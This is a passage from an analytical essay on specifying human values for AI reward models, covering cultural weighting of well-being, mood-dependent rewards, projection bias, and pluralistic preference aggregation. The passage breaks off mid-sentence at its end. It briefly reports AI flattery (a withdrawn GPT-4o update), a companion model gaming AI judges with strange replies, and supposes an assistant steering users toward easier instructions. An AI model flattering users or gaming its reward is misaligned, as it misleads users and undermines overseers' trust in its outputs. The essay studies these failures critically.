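The psychologists Hidefumi Hitokoto and Yukiko Uchida developed a questionnaire for another kind of well-being, which they call *interdependent happiness*. The questionnaire covers harmony with other people, an ordinary and untroubled life, and sharing in the well-being of one's group. One of its nine statements is about believing that "you and those around you are happy". The idea of interdependent happiness comes from East Asian cultures with a Confucian heritage, but people in many other group-oriented cultures also value it.

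### Weighting well-being by what a culture values

If cultures value different kinds of well-being, a measure could give each kind more weight where people value it more. Krys, Haas and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Introduction to a Culturally Sensitive Measure of Well-Being* with 12,888 people in 49 countries, 85 percent of them students. Participants rated statements about life satisfaction and interdependent happiness, each for themselves and for their families. They rated every statement twice, from 1 to 9, once about their actual lives and once for how far "the ideal or perfect person" would agree with it.

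The ideal ratings set each country's weights, and the weights turn a person's actual ratings into a score:

weight of one kind = average ideal rating for that kind ÷ sum of the average ideal ratings for all four kinds

score = sum of (weight × actual rating) over the four kinds.

An invented example with two countries and two kinds of well-being shows the effect weights can have. People in country A give life satisfaction an ideal rating of 7 and interdependent happiness an ideal rating of 3, so their weights are 0.7 and 0.3. In country B the ideal ratings are reversed, so the weights are 0.3 and 0.7.

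| | Life satisfaction | Interdependent happiness | Score by A's weights | Score by B's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 7 | 5 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Country B | 5.5 | 7 | 5.95 | 6.55 |

A researcher from country A who applied A's weights to both countries would put A ahead, 6.4 to 5.95. If each country uses its own weights, country B leads, 6.55 to 6.4.

Countries differ only slightly in how much weight they give each kind of well-being. People idealised interdependent happiness more than life satisfaction in 21 countries and life satisfaction more in 17, with no clear difference in 11. But the weights for the four kinds of well-being were all within about 2.5 percentage points of 25 percent, the value each would have if all four were weighted equally. Japan was the most unusual country, with weights of about 22.5 percent for personal life satisfaction and 27.1 percent for the family's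 interdependent happiness.

When Krys and colleagues compared their ranking with one based only on personal life satisfaction, 36 countries moved by fewer than three places, but Malaysia rose 19, Norway rose 15 and France fell 13. Krys and colleagues attribute these large moves partly to the local weights, but the weights are too similar to have had much effect. Norway's weight for personal satisfaction was about 24.4 percent. Even if Norwegians had rated the other three kinds of well-being one point higher than personal satisfaction, using 24.4 percent instead of an equal 25 percent would have added only about 0.006 points to their score. Nearly all of Norway's rise must come from including the other three kinds, which a measure with the same weights everywhere could also include.

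The other results are modest too. Within countries, how often people felt positive emotions correlated slightly more strongly with the new measure than with life satisfaction (an average of 0.455 against 0.429). For negative emotions, the correlation with the new measure was slightly weaker (−0.215 against −0.234). Krys and colleagues describe the measure as a "slight, yet important" improvement and think its main advance is conceptual.

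They also found that more individualistic countries had higher life satisfaction, after allowing for national income, but not clearly higher scores on the new measure. They take this as a sign that their measure is less biased towards individualism. The result would support that conclusion if people in individualistic countries were in fact no better off, but that is one of the things we need a fair measure to find out.

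They also argue that life satisfaction underestimates well-being in much of the world, because most countries scored higher on interdependent happiness. In Georgia, Japan, China and Korea the difference was more than 0.7 points. But the two questionnaires contain different statements, and it may be easier to agree that the people around you are happy than that your conditions are excellent. Taking a weighted average of the two means assuming that a 6 on one represents as much well-being as a 6 on the other, which isn't necessarily true.

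Comparing countries also requires each questionnaire to work the same way everywhere, and 21 of the 90 invariance tests that Krys and colleagues ran failed. Local weights cannot correct for unequal intercepts, because they change how much an answer counts without changing what it means. *Happiness around the world*, a study of 63 countries by Gardiner and others, found that well-being questionnaires tend to work better in the culture that produced them, according to Krys and colleagues. That is a good reason to use questionnaires from several cultures, but these two questionnaires still leave out much that people value elsewhere, such as spirituality, which has strong links to well-being in Africa and Latin America.

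### Whether local weights remove the common yardstick

A more basic objection is that scores calculated with different weights can't be compared at all. If B scores 6.55 by its own weights and A scores 6.4 by its own, it isn't clear what B has more of.

A defender of a single fixed measure can say that B's people have more of what their culture values. On this view, the same function scores everyone by how much they have of what their culture values. It takes the culture's weights as an input, just as the visitor's formula for a joke took a family's customs as an input.

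This answer makes the scores comparable, but it can rank a country lower even when its people have more of both kinds of well-being. Suppose country C scores 6 on life satisfaction and 7.5 on interdependent happiness, half a point above B on both. If C has the same weights as A, its score is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 7.5 = 6.45, which is below B's 6.55. C ranks lower because its people put more weight on life satisfaction, the lower of their two scores. A defender of this answer could accept that ranking, but someone deciding which country needs help probably would not.

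A country's score can also rise without anyone's life improving. If people in A came to value life satisfaction alone, A's score would rise from 6.4 to 7 only because they now wanted just what they already had. The worry about adaptive preferences applies here too.

Using the same weights for every country avoids both problems, but someone has to choose the weights. If life satisfaction has weight *w* and interdependent happiness has weight 1 − *w*, A scores 5 + 2*w* and B scores 7 − 1.5*w*, so A leads only when *w* is above 4/7. Equal weights would put B ahead, 6.25 to 6, but weighting two things equally is also a judgement about their value. C beats B whatever the shared weights are. A cautious researcher could publish both scores for each country and rank two countries only when one leads at every reasonable weight, which would leave A and B unranked.

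The objection is much weaker when a government is choosing a policy for its own people. Suppose a policy would raise life satisfaction by 1 point and lower interdependent happiness by 0.6. By A's weights, the policy produces a gain of 0.7 − 0.18 = 0.52, and by B's weights, it produces a loss of 0.42 − 0.3 = 0.12. A should adopt the policy and B should reject it, and neither government needs to know which country is happier. Similarly, the visitor only has to decide what would be best for the family in front of her.

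Even then, the weights describe a country's average, not each person in it. Krys and colleagues acknowledge that they treated each country as a single culture. Someone in B who rates her life satisfaction 7 and her interdependent happiness 5 scores 5.6 by B's weights. If she values the two as people in A do, her score should be 6.4, and the policy that B rejected would have made her better off.

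## Specifying values that depend on mood and setting

A measure that uses a country's average weights can be wrong about a woman who cares more about her own satisfaction than her compatriots do. The natural remedy is to include more information about her in the measure. *Context-sensitive specification* means stating what people want in a way that varies with their state, role or setting. The visitor's formula for a joke is a small example.

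Anyone who relies on such a specification has to find out what mood a person is in and what that person's culture expects, and then decide how much a wish should count if it may be gone by tomorrow.

### Scores with context as an input

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a reward of the form R(*s*, *c*), where *s* is the situation an AI system is in and *c* is the context, such as the user's instructions. Engineers could train a separate model for each value and combine the results with weights that depend on the context. Users could also set the context by choosing a mode, which some AI assistants already allow.

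Tan and colleagues think a single number is enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, because people usually know how they want to trade quality against cost, or time against comfort. But they doubt that a reward learned in one context will work well in another.

Rewards that vary with context can also create a bad incentive. By the earlier ratings, the visitor can score at most 9 with a cheerful man and 8 with a grieving one, so she would avoid the bereaved if she wanted the highest total over many visits. An AI assistant that adds up its rewards might likewise persuade people to give it easier instructions.

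One answer is to subtract the best available score in each context from every score in that context. Joking with the cheerful man and sympathizing with the grieving one then both score 0, while joking with the grieving man scores −7 and sympathizing with the cheerful man scores −5. A visitor who always picks the best response gains nothing by choosing whom to visit. But if she often misjudges grieving people, she still scores higher by avoiding them.

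Tan and colleagues suggest a more thorough solution that draws on incomparable options. The system would rank two courses of events only if both contained the same contexts at the same times, and would treat all other pairs as incomparable. It would try to do well with whoever it met, but have no preference about whom to meet. They say it is unclear how to build this at scale, and that systems with limited powers may not need it.

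### Considerations that switch off

Context can change whether a consideration counts at all, as well as how much weight it has. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy points out that having promised to do something is normally a reason to do it, but a promise extracted by threats gives no reason at all, rather than a reason that the threats outweigh.

Some customs allow no exceptions. The visitor's formula subtracts 6 points for joking in a family that forbids laughter during mourning, so a joke worth 12 points before the penalty would still score 6 and outscore offering sympathy. If the family regards the ban as absolute, she should rule out jokes first and then choose the best remaining response. The earlier proof about weighted scores relied on a constraint of this kind.

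Such rules are easy to check, because anyone can see which one applied and dispute it, but they are harder to write, because each exception needs its own rule. The dead man may have asked for jokes at his funeral, for example, or a child in the house may badly need to laugh. Dancy doubts that any set of principles could cover every case.

### Norms that come with a role

The visitor could also ask what a good neighbour would do. The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen contrasted a *logic of consequences*, in which a person compares the results of each option, with a *logic of appropriateness*, in which she asks what kind of situation this is, who she is in it, and what a person like her does in such a situation. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), by Joel Leibo and colleagues, applies thinking similar to the second to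 AI. An assistant that helps write comedy should not behave like one that answers a shop's customers, even if the same person uses both.

Tan and colleagues want AI systems to meet the standards of their social roles instead of maximising anyone's preferences. They argue that much current training already works like this. When a company asks people which of two answers is more helpful or truthful, they apply a standard for assistants rather than report which answer they would enjoy more.

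For a general assistant, they propose a good human assistant as the ideal. Such an assistant would admit that it doesn't fully know what the person wants and be slow to assume that a preference from one setting holds in another. When the person faces a hard choice, it would help them decide without claiming to know which option is better. It would let the person's values change without steering the change. It might also refuse an angry user's request to harm someone.

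Roles can also limit what mood should affect. A pharmacist may speak more gently to a grieving customer, but she should not change the dose. A measure with mood as an input would need this distinction added, whereas it is already part of what people mean by a good pharmacist.

But a role seldom specifies exactly what to do. A visitor told to "be a tactful neighbour" still needs to know whether this man wants to laugh today. Roles can also be unjust. An assistant that adopted a community's idea of a good widow might support a custom that gives widows less comfort. Tan and colleagues accept that people will have to decide the standards together.

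### How much the same person varies

A measure could rely on a single assessment of each person's character and ignore their moods if people changed little from day to day. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, by Tamunotonye Harry and four colleagues, presents Chameleon, a dataset meant to show how much people change. It contains 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users. Each user contributed three posts, each from a different forum, such as one about relationships or one about personal finance.

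Harry and colleagues used two programs to pick out features of each post. One counts words from emotional and social word lists, and the other uses the language model GPT-4o to find psychological patterns. They then had GPT-4o, rather than the users, answer 171 questionnaire items as if it had written the post, once from each set of features. This gave every post a profile on 26 scales covering personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk.

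They split the variation in these profiles as follows:

stable share = Var(trait) ÷ [Var(trait) + Var(state) + Var(error)].

The stable share was 26 percent with one program and 28 percent with the other. The researchers attribute the remaining 72 to 74 percent to people's changing states, but they estimated state and error together, so that figure also includes GPT-4o's errors. A man whose mood never changed would appear to vary if the model made different errors on each of his posts.

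Having only three posts per person adds another problem. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that sampling error inflates their estimate of how much people differ from one another. To see how large this effect could be, suppose the scores are random numbers with variance *v*. The average of three such numbers has variance *v*/3, so a calculation that doesn't correct for this would find a stable share of

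(*v*/3) ÷ (*v*/3 + *v*) = 25 percent,

although nothing about anyone is stable. The shares they report for single scales run from about 25 to 31 percent. If they made no correction, a reported share of 27 percent would correspond to a true one of less than 4 percent.

They regard the inflation as harmless because it means the within-person share may be even higher than 74 percent. But they also cite earlier personality research in which the stable share was typically 20 to 40 percent. A stable share of 4 percent would more likely mean that the profiles are mostly noise than that Reddit users have almost no lasting traits.

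Their other evidence has similar weaknesses. They argue that noise would have made the 26 scales differ more, but with 1,667 people, noise alone would put every scale close to 25 percent. They also sorted the posts into six psychological types and found that 94.7 percent of users had posts of at least two types. If posts fell at random into six equally common types, the figure would be 97.2 percent.

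The two programs' scores barely agreed on single scales, such as anxiety, with an average correlation of 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Whole profiles agreed much better, with an average correlation of 0.71. But this could happen even if neither program could tell one person from another, because nearly everyone scores higher on kindness than on gambling.

The profiles do contain some information, because they pick up what people are writing about. With both programs, posts on a forum for suicidal people indicated more anxiety and less confidence than posts on a general forum, and posts about personal finance indicated more concern with security. But Chameleon doesn't provide a reliable figure for how much people vary from one occasion to another, and the earlier research is better evidence that they vary a lot.

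### Whether language models notice

Harry and colleagues also tested whether language models adapt to a person's state. They wrote descriptions of the six types, including a distressed, vulnerable person and a driven, assertive one. Three models answered 127 questions, such as whether to lend money to relatives who may not repay it, both with each description and without any. The researchers measured how similar the answers were in meaning and concluded that the models were "state-blind", because they gave distressed and driven people essentially the same response.

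The instructions weaken this conclusion because the researchers told each model to answer as if it were the person described. This tested whether a model can play an anxious man, but a model that does so badly may still know how to adapt its answers when talking to one.

The answers were also less alike than the term "state-blind" suggests. On a scale where 0 means identical in meaning, answers with a description differed from answers without one by about 0.21 on average. Even for the two descriptions that produced the most similar answers, the difference was 0.17. The models were GPT-4o and two smaller ones from 2024, so the test is weak evidence about newer systems.

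### Answers that adapt and scores that don't

The researchers then took answers that GPT-4o had written without any description and had three reward models score them. Adding a description of the user to the prompt changed the scores of these identical answers by the following amounts, in standard deviations:

| Reward model | Distressed user | Driven user |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | +0.76 | +0.31 |
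| DeBERTa | −1.08 | −1.11 |
| Skywork | −1.12 | −1.02 |

Each model's scores moved in the same direction for all six descriptions. The models therefore differ mainly in how their scores respond to any description in the prompt, and much less in how they respond to distress. Harry and colleagues instead emphasise that one model favours distressed users while another penalises them, and they warn that training will pass these biases on to AI systems.

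Such a shift would not necessarily affect training either. The standard formula for fitting reward models to pairs of answers uses only the difference between the two scores. If a model adds 5 points to every answer for distressed users, the differences stay the same. Common training methods also compare several answers to one prompt, so the 5 points cancel there too. A more informative test would have been whether a description changed which of two answers scored higher.

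Harry and colleagues argue that a reward model should ignore who the user is, so they do not want it to capture mood or culture. They compare it to an assessor who should not mark a teacher down for having struggling students. Yet they also want an AI system's answers to adapt to the user's mood. A system that learns to maximise a score that ignores mood learns to give everyone the same answer, so their rule would produce the insensitivity to mood that they criticise.

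A teacher should be able to earn as high a mark with struggling students as with confident ones if she teaches each group well, but she shouldn't get the same mark for giving both groups the same lesson. An AI system's answers can be scored in a similar way by subtracting the best available score in the user's mood from each answer's score. The ranking of answers can then change with the user's mood, while the best answer for a sad user scores as high as the best answer for a happy one.

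### Reward models that take account of culture

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested culture as an input more directly in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, using 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures and languages. For each prompt, a reward model has to pick the one culturally suitable answer out of four, so guessing would get 25 percent right. The best model scored 76.5 percent. Questions about values were the hardest, and those about safety were the easiest.

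To find out what the models were responding to, the researchers altered some of the answers. In one version they changed the cultural content but kept phrases that named the culture. In others they kept the content but removed those phrases, reworded the answer or translated it. The best models' scores changed most when the content changed. Weaker models' scores depended more on the wording, the language and whether the culture was named, so a system trained with one of them might learn to mention China often without learning what is polite there.

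Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models to write out cultural criteria before choosing between two answers. In tests on Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, this raised a small model's score from 62.6 to 78.8 percent. Much of that gain probably comes from the training data, because a rival method reached 75.5 percent when they trained it on the same data. The criteria may account for about three points.

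*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that is closer to the function defenders of a single measure have in mind. The model takes the name of a culture, a social scene, a question and an answer, and returns one number for how appropriate the answer is. In one scene, colleagues in a German office give a departing worker a present, and the local norm is to open it in front of them. CRISP ranked the answer that followed this norm above a polite answer that advised thanking everyone and opening the present later in private, while general reward models ranked the polite answer higher.

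The researchers used language models to generate eight answers to each question and a reward model to select one. An AI judge, given the relevant norm, scored the selected answers from 1 to 5. The researchers repeated this on a separate benchmark with its own scale.

| How the answer was chosen | Their own test | Separate benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.60 | 56.93 |
| Best general reward model | 3.82 | 56.68 |
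| CRISP | 3.89 | 59.54 |

On the researchers' own test, a general reward model many times larger than CRISP achieved about three quarters of CRISP's gain over random choice. On the separate benchmark, no general model beat random choice. The benchmark result is stronger evidence for CRISP, because the AI judge in the first test also scored the answers CRISP was trained on, so CRISP may have learned to match that judge's scoring. However, human raters agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with one another.

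Yuan and colleagues then used CRISP to train language models. A small model's score on their own test rose from 3.27 to 3.69. A larger model's score rose from 3.71 to 3.95, but it gained almost nothing on the separate benchmark. Training also made answers worse when a model had clearly recognised the norm beforehand. Also rewarding models for identifying the norm reduced this damage.

CRISP outputs a single number, yet it can rank the same two answers differently for different cultures. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that anything guided by a single number must treat different cultures the same way. But it scores only appropriateness, and the researchers built each scene around one norm they chose in advance. The test includes nothing like the neighbour's choice between a feast and a quiet evening, so it doesn't settle whether all values share a scale.

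### Whose verdict counts when a mood passes

Suppose the measure knows that the neighbour is cheerful today, and he tells the visitor how he would like her to behave next week. He may be grieving by then. People tend to assume that they will want later what they want now, which economists call *projection bias*. In 2003 George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin described it with a simple formula:

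predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future mood + α × value in the present mood.

If α is 0, the prediction is correct, and if α is 1, the person can't imagine feeling any different. By the earlier ratings, a cheerful man who thinks ahead to a day of grief predicts a value of 1 + 8α for a joke and 8 − 4α for sympathy. If α is 0.5, the predicted values are 5 and 6, so he rightly asks for sympathy. If α is 0.6, they are 5.8 and 5.6, so he asks for a joke, which he will hate.

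Hunger and weather can affect the choices people make for later. When Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week, those who were hungry at the time were more likely to pick something unhealthy. A later study of American catalogue orders found that people were more likely to return winter clothing and equipment if they had ordered it on a colder day. The bias was small in that case, as a temperature 30 degrees Fahrenheit lower on the day of the order raised the chance of a return by about 4 percent.

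Stated preferences may therefore be a poor guide to what someone will need. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built an AI companion for the company NatureSelect on this assumption. Their example is a user who says he likes enthusiastic, emotional replies but prefers calm, practical help when he is under great stress. Their reward model infers what kind of person the user is and what he needs now from the recent conversation, rather than from what he says about himself, and then evaluates whether a reply fits.

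The example is plausible, but the method gives the system a reason to disregard anything the user says about himself. During development, the annotators who had supplied the conversations checked these inferences. In ordinary use, only the user can check them, and the system could simply ask him whether he wants practical advice today.

Sometimes a person's earlier wish should take priority over a later one. Some people with bipolar disorder write instructions while they are well, asking doctors and relatives not to act on what they demand during a manic episode. They trust their judgement more when they are calm than when they are ill, and most of their friends would agree.

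How long the consequences last also matters. A joke is over in a minute, so the neighbour's mood that afternoon is the best guide to whether he would welcome one. If he announces the same afternoon that he is selling his brother's house, a good friend would suggest that he wait a month. She would give his mood less weight because he will have to live with the sale after his mood changes.

Waiting doesn't help if grief has changed what the neighbour cares about. Tan and colleagues distinguish changes that come from learning more from changes in the values themselves. If the neighbour has learned that the house is damp, his new preference is better informed than his old one. If his brother's death has made him care less about property and more about friends, neither preference is better informed, so an assistant can't choose between them on that basis. Tan and colleagues see no obvious way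 to say which changes in values an assistant may encourage.

### Pleasing people

A system that reads moods well could also use this skill to flatter. Suppose the neighbour has quarrelled with his brother's widow and wants to hear that she was entirely to blame. Agreeing will cheer him up today but may estrange him from her. A measure that counts how he feels straight after the visit would reward the visitor for agreeing.

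In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. The Echo-N1 team had a related problem when they used leading AI models to judge whether their companion sounded human. The reward kept rising while the companion produced strange replies that fooled the judges.

Measuring mood is dangerous mainly when a good mood becomes the goal. For example, a visitor trying to help a man get along with the widow next door can use his mood to decide how gently to speak, but judge her success by whether the two are on good terms a month later. That outcome is harder to measure, and a company that earns money when people enjoy each conversation has little reason to try to measure it.

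### Typecasting people by nationality

A measure that takes culture as an input can treat a person as typical of their country. CRISP learned from about 1,600 norms covering 19 cultures, an average of fewer than 90 each, and many of them come from quiz questions about customs or food. Yuan and colleagues warn against using it to stereotype people or to predict behaviour from cultural identity alone. Yet CRISP takes the label "German" as an input and has no input to indicate that a particular German would be embarrassed to open a present in front of his colleagues.

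The test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues has a similar limitation. Its questions about values come from the World Values Survey, and the researchers used them to capture public opinion in each nation. A reward model that does well on them may have learned only what most people in a country think, so it could wrongly attribute the majority's views to someone who disagrees with them.

Nationality is less harmful as a first guess that a measure quickly revises. Take the earlier example of two countries where 60 and 40 percent of people would welcome a joke during mourning. Suppose that half of those who would welcome one make a joke themselves at the door, compared with a tenth of the others. If the neighbour opens with a joke, the chance that he would welcome one is

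0.6 × 0.5 ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 88 percent

if he comes from the first country, and 77 percent if he comes from the second. If a second joke is equally informative, the figures are 97 and 94 percent. By then his nationality hardly matters. But the visitor learns this only if she listens before she acts, and a system that answers a stranger's first message has little except the label to go on.

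### Reading moods without permission

The more a measure depends on mood, the more information it needs about people's private feelings. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble cites the imbalance of power in these places, since employees and pupils can't easily refuse. It also cites doubts about the science, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person's expression varies over time. So the cultural differences that make a context-blind measure unfair also make it hard to infer people's moods.

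The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythm. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, it does not cover inferences from the content of written text. A school may not use a camera to work out which pupils are unhappy. This ban wouldn't stop it from using a chatbot to work that out from what they write, though data protection law would still apply. Echo-N1's method also infers people's needs from what they write in a conversation.

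The visitor can learn the neighbour's mood by asking how he is bearing up. In the earlier example, she lost one point per visit by asking, but asking lets the neighbour decide how much to tell her. He can say he is fine and would rather talk about football.

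## Specifying several sets of values without averaging them

The visitor can learn what would suit the neighbour by asking how he is bearing up. But she could learn everything about his family and his brother's widow's family and still find that the two families want different things. *Pluralistic specification* means stating what people want while keeping several values, or several groups' values, separate instead of merging them into one score.

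### What merging does

Suppose the neighbour asks his guests to compare three ways of marking his brother's birthday: a feast, a supper and a silent vigil. His own relatives, who make up 60 percent of the guests, prefer the feast, then the supper, then the vigil. The widow's relatives, the other 40 percent, prefer the supper, then the vigil, then the feast. If an engineer trains a reward model on these comparisons, the supper gets the highest score, although most guests put the feast first.

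The standard training method assumes that one set of scores lies behind everyone's choices. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that when people disagree, and a model trained this way has no information about who made which choice, it ranks the options by *Borda count*. An option's Borda count is its average share of the vote against the other options.

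| | Against feast | Against supper | Against vigil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feast | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Supper | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Vigil | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

No three scores can reproduce all these shares. The best fit puts the supper about 0.31 above the feast, which implies that 42 percent of guests prefer the feast to the supper. The true figure is 60 percent, and more data would not correct the error.

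The supper is still a defensible choice, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that Borda's rule favours options that most people find acceptable, and that its critics think it rewards blandness. But the engineer may not know that the training method applies this rule. Many developers also replace the shares with the majority's preference on each pair before training. The feast wins both its comparisons, so this step, which looks like tidying the data, would put the feast first and decide which family gets its way.

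The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model that can give any option any score, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. The result therefore depends on which options are on the list. Without the vigil, the feast beats the supper 60 to 40. With a second, almost identical vigil, the supper's average rises to 80 percent while the feast's stays at 60. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so this can easily happen. Real reward models also have to score every answer with one formula, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can prefer the worse of two answers even when everyone agrees which is better.

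Guests could also influence the result by lying. If the neighbour's relatives claimed to prefer the vigil to the supper, the supper's average would fall to 40 percent and the vigil's would rise to 50, so the feast would win with 60.

### Strength of feeling

The guests' choices do not show how much they care. Here are two sets of invented ratings that fit the same choices:

| | His relatives (feast, supper, vigil) | Her relatives (feast, supper, vigil) | Average for feast | Average for supper |
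|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 10, 1, 0 | 4, 6, 5 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| Second case | 6, 5, 4 | 0, 10, 9 | 3.6 | 7.0 |

If every guest always picks the occasion they prefer, the reward model learns the same scores in both cases. It therefore favours the supper in both, although the supper has the higher average rating only in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method of learning from such comparisons can always rank options correctly by average rating. Real people waver when two options are nearly equal, so their choices contain some information about how strongly they feel, but generally not enough to produce the correct ranking.

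They illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to tell whether they can afford college.

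They also tested what happens when a reward model merges two standards. In one set of comparisons, people had chosen the more helpful answer, and in another the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher 52.4 percent of the time. The figure was 3.7 percent for a model trained only on the harmlessness data and 25.1 percent for a model trained on both.

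Their remedy was a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores. Where the two standards conflict, the range is wide, and a cautious system can judge the answer by the low end. In the more successful version, judging by the low end reduced the preference for harmful answers to 13.4 percent. The model's accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary merged model. But this method gives the most critical standard the most influence, which suits requests for dangerous information better than everyday choices such as what to have for a birthday supper.

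### Arrow's theorem and Harsanyi's

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule for combining rankings has some fault of this kind. He considered rules that take any possible rankings of three or more options by a finite group of people and return one complete and transitive ranking for the group. He set three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
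- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

No rule meets all three conditions. Borda's rule breaks the second, because removing the vigil reverses the order of the feast and the supper. Majority votes on each pair meet the second condition, but they can form a cycle, in which case they don't produce a ranking.

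Any single social measure that uses only people's rankings and has to work for every possible set of rankings therefore has at least one of these faults. A rule that only has to work for some sets of rankings can avoid them. For example, majority votes never form a cycle if occasions can be placed on a line from lively to silent and each person likes an occasion less the further it is from their favourite. A measure can also avoid Arrow's result by using strength of feeling, if that strength can be compared between people.

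John Harsanyi, another economist, showed in 1955 that such a measure for a group must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if two conditions hold. The first is that each member's preferences among lotteries, and the group's, satisfy the four axioms of the utility theorem. The second is that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is.

This is a powerful argument for a single social measure, but it does not determine the weights, so the old problem of comparing one person's scale with another's remains.

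The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the group may have good reason to break the axioms. If two nieces want the dead man's watch equally, a weighted sum with equal weights is the same whichever niece is given the watch, or if they toss a coin for it. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. A defender of Harsanyi can count the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome, but then someone has to judge how much fairness is worth.

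Halpern and colleagues give an example of another measure that favours equality. One answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but multiplying the two halves' values gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second, so the first is preferred. To apply this rule, an engineer has to know how strongly people feel. With only one comparison per person, the engineer can't tell whether nobody minds or two equal camps feel strongly. Two comparisons per person can be enough, but only under further assumptions about how people's preferences vary.

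A group can also choose without a ranking. A *maximal lottery* picks an option at random, with the chances set so that no other option or lottery would beat the lottery on average in majority votes. If three options beat one another in a circle by equal margins, each gets a one-in-three chance. But an option that beats all the others is certain to win, so the neighbour would hold the feast every year, even though 40 percent of his guests like the feast least.

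### Three kinds of pluralism

Many AI systems can give different answers to different people, so they don't always need one answer for everyone. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a system can be pluralistic. Suppose people ask a chatbot whether it is all right to joke at a funeral.

- *Overton pluralism*: the chatbot sets out all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
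- *Steerable pluralism*: the chatbot answers from a chosen perspective, such as that of a particular religion, and represents it faithfully.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the chatbot gives each answer as often as a particular population would. If 60 percent of that population would say yes, it says yes in 60 percent of conversations.

The first kind suits someone who wants advice and has time to think. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is some, but not conclusive, evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Someone has to decide how much agreement is significant, and a threshold set too low would make a fringe opinion look as well supported as a common one.

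Steering is more useful to a person who already knows which tradition matters to her, but the chatbot may give her a stereotype of that tradition. The people who run the chatbot must also decide which perspectives to exclude, such as those that promote hatred.

Matching a population is useful for trying out survey questions, because a researcher wants to know how answers will vary. It is a poor way to give advice, because the widow and her brother-in-law could ask the same question and get opposite answers by chance. A harmful opinion would also appear as often as people hold it, unless someone limited the range of answers first. Sorensen and colleagues report evidence that standard alignment training may make models worse at matching populations.

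An engineer can still use one number to train a pluralistic chatbot. For example, she could score each answer by the share of reasonable views it includes, so the chatbot would maximise its score by presenting several views. This would not merge the views, but the engineer would have to choose which ones count as reasonable.

### A set of scores that disagrees as people do

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a small set of weighted reward models. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that score one answer higher equals the share of people who prefer that answer.

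Two models are enough to reproduce all three shares for the neighbour's guests exactly, including the 60 percent who prefer the feast to the supper. One model, with a weight of 0.6, ranks the feast first, the supper second and the vigil last. The other, with a weight of 0.4, ranks the supper first, the vigil second and the feast last.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard in general, but an approximately calibrated one can be small. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed for an average squared error of ε grows no faster than 1/ε. In practice, they train one model on the observed shares, train the next on the errors that remain, adjust the weights, and repeat. They don't need to know who made each choice or to sort people into groups.

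They tested it on four datasets, three with human raters and one with scores from other models. On new prompts, sets of two to four models matched the observed shares better than any single ranking could, and using more than about six brought little further improvement.

A single ranking is a weak baseline. If people split 63 to 37 between two options, it has to predict 100 to 0, for a squared error of 0.37², or about 0.14. An ordinary reward model can represent such a split with a small gap between two scores, but this comparison leaves out the size of that gap. The results show that a few models together can represent disagreement that a single ranking hides. They don't show how much better the set is than one model whose score gaps predict the split.

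Calibrating a set to match how people split on each pair of options also leaves some disagreements unknown. Suppose half the guests rank the feast first, the supper second and the vigil last, and the other half rank them in reverse. The guests then split evenly on every pair. They would also split evenly if half ranked the supper first, the feast second and the vigil last, and the rest ranked them in reverse. A calibrated set could represent either case, even though nobody puts the supper first in the first case and half the guests do in the second. Asking people to choose the best of the three would separate the two cases.

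The researchers also prove that they can remove models with extreme views while keeping the rest fairly well calibrated. This could stop a system from acting on a view that almost everyone rejects. But they define an extreme view by how often it disagrees with the population, so the method could also remove a small minority's well-founded objection.

Someone still has to decide how to use the set. A system can present every model's preferred answer, let the user pick a model, or choose one at random according to the weights. These options correspond to the three kinds of pluralism. Halpern and colleagues say that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than any of these options on highly contested questions.

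### Scores for persons

An engineer who knows who made each choice can fit a score to each person. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies a common design in which everyone shares a list of features but has their own weights. Person *i*'s score for answer *a* to question *x* is

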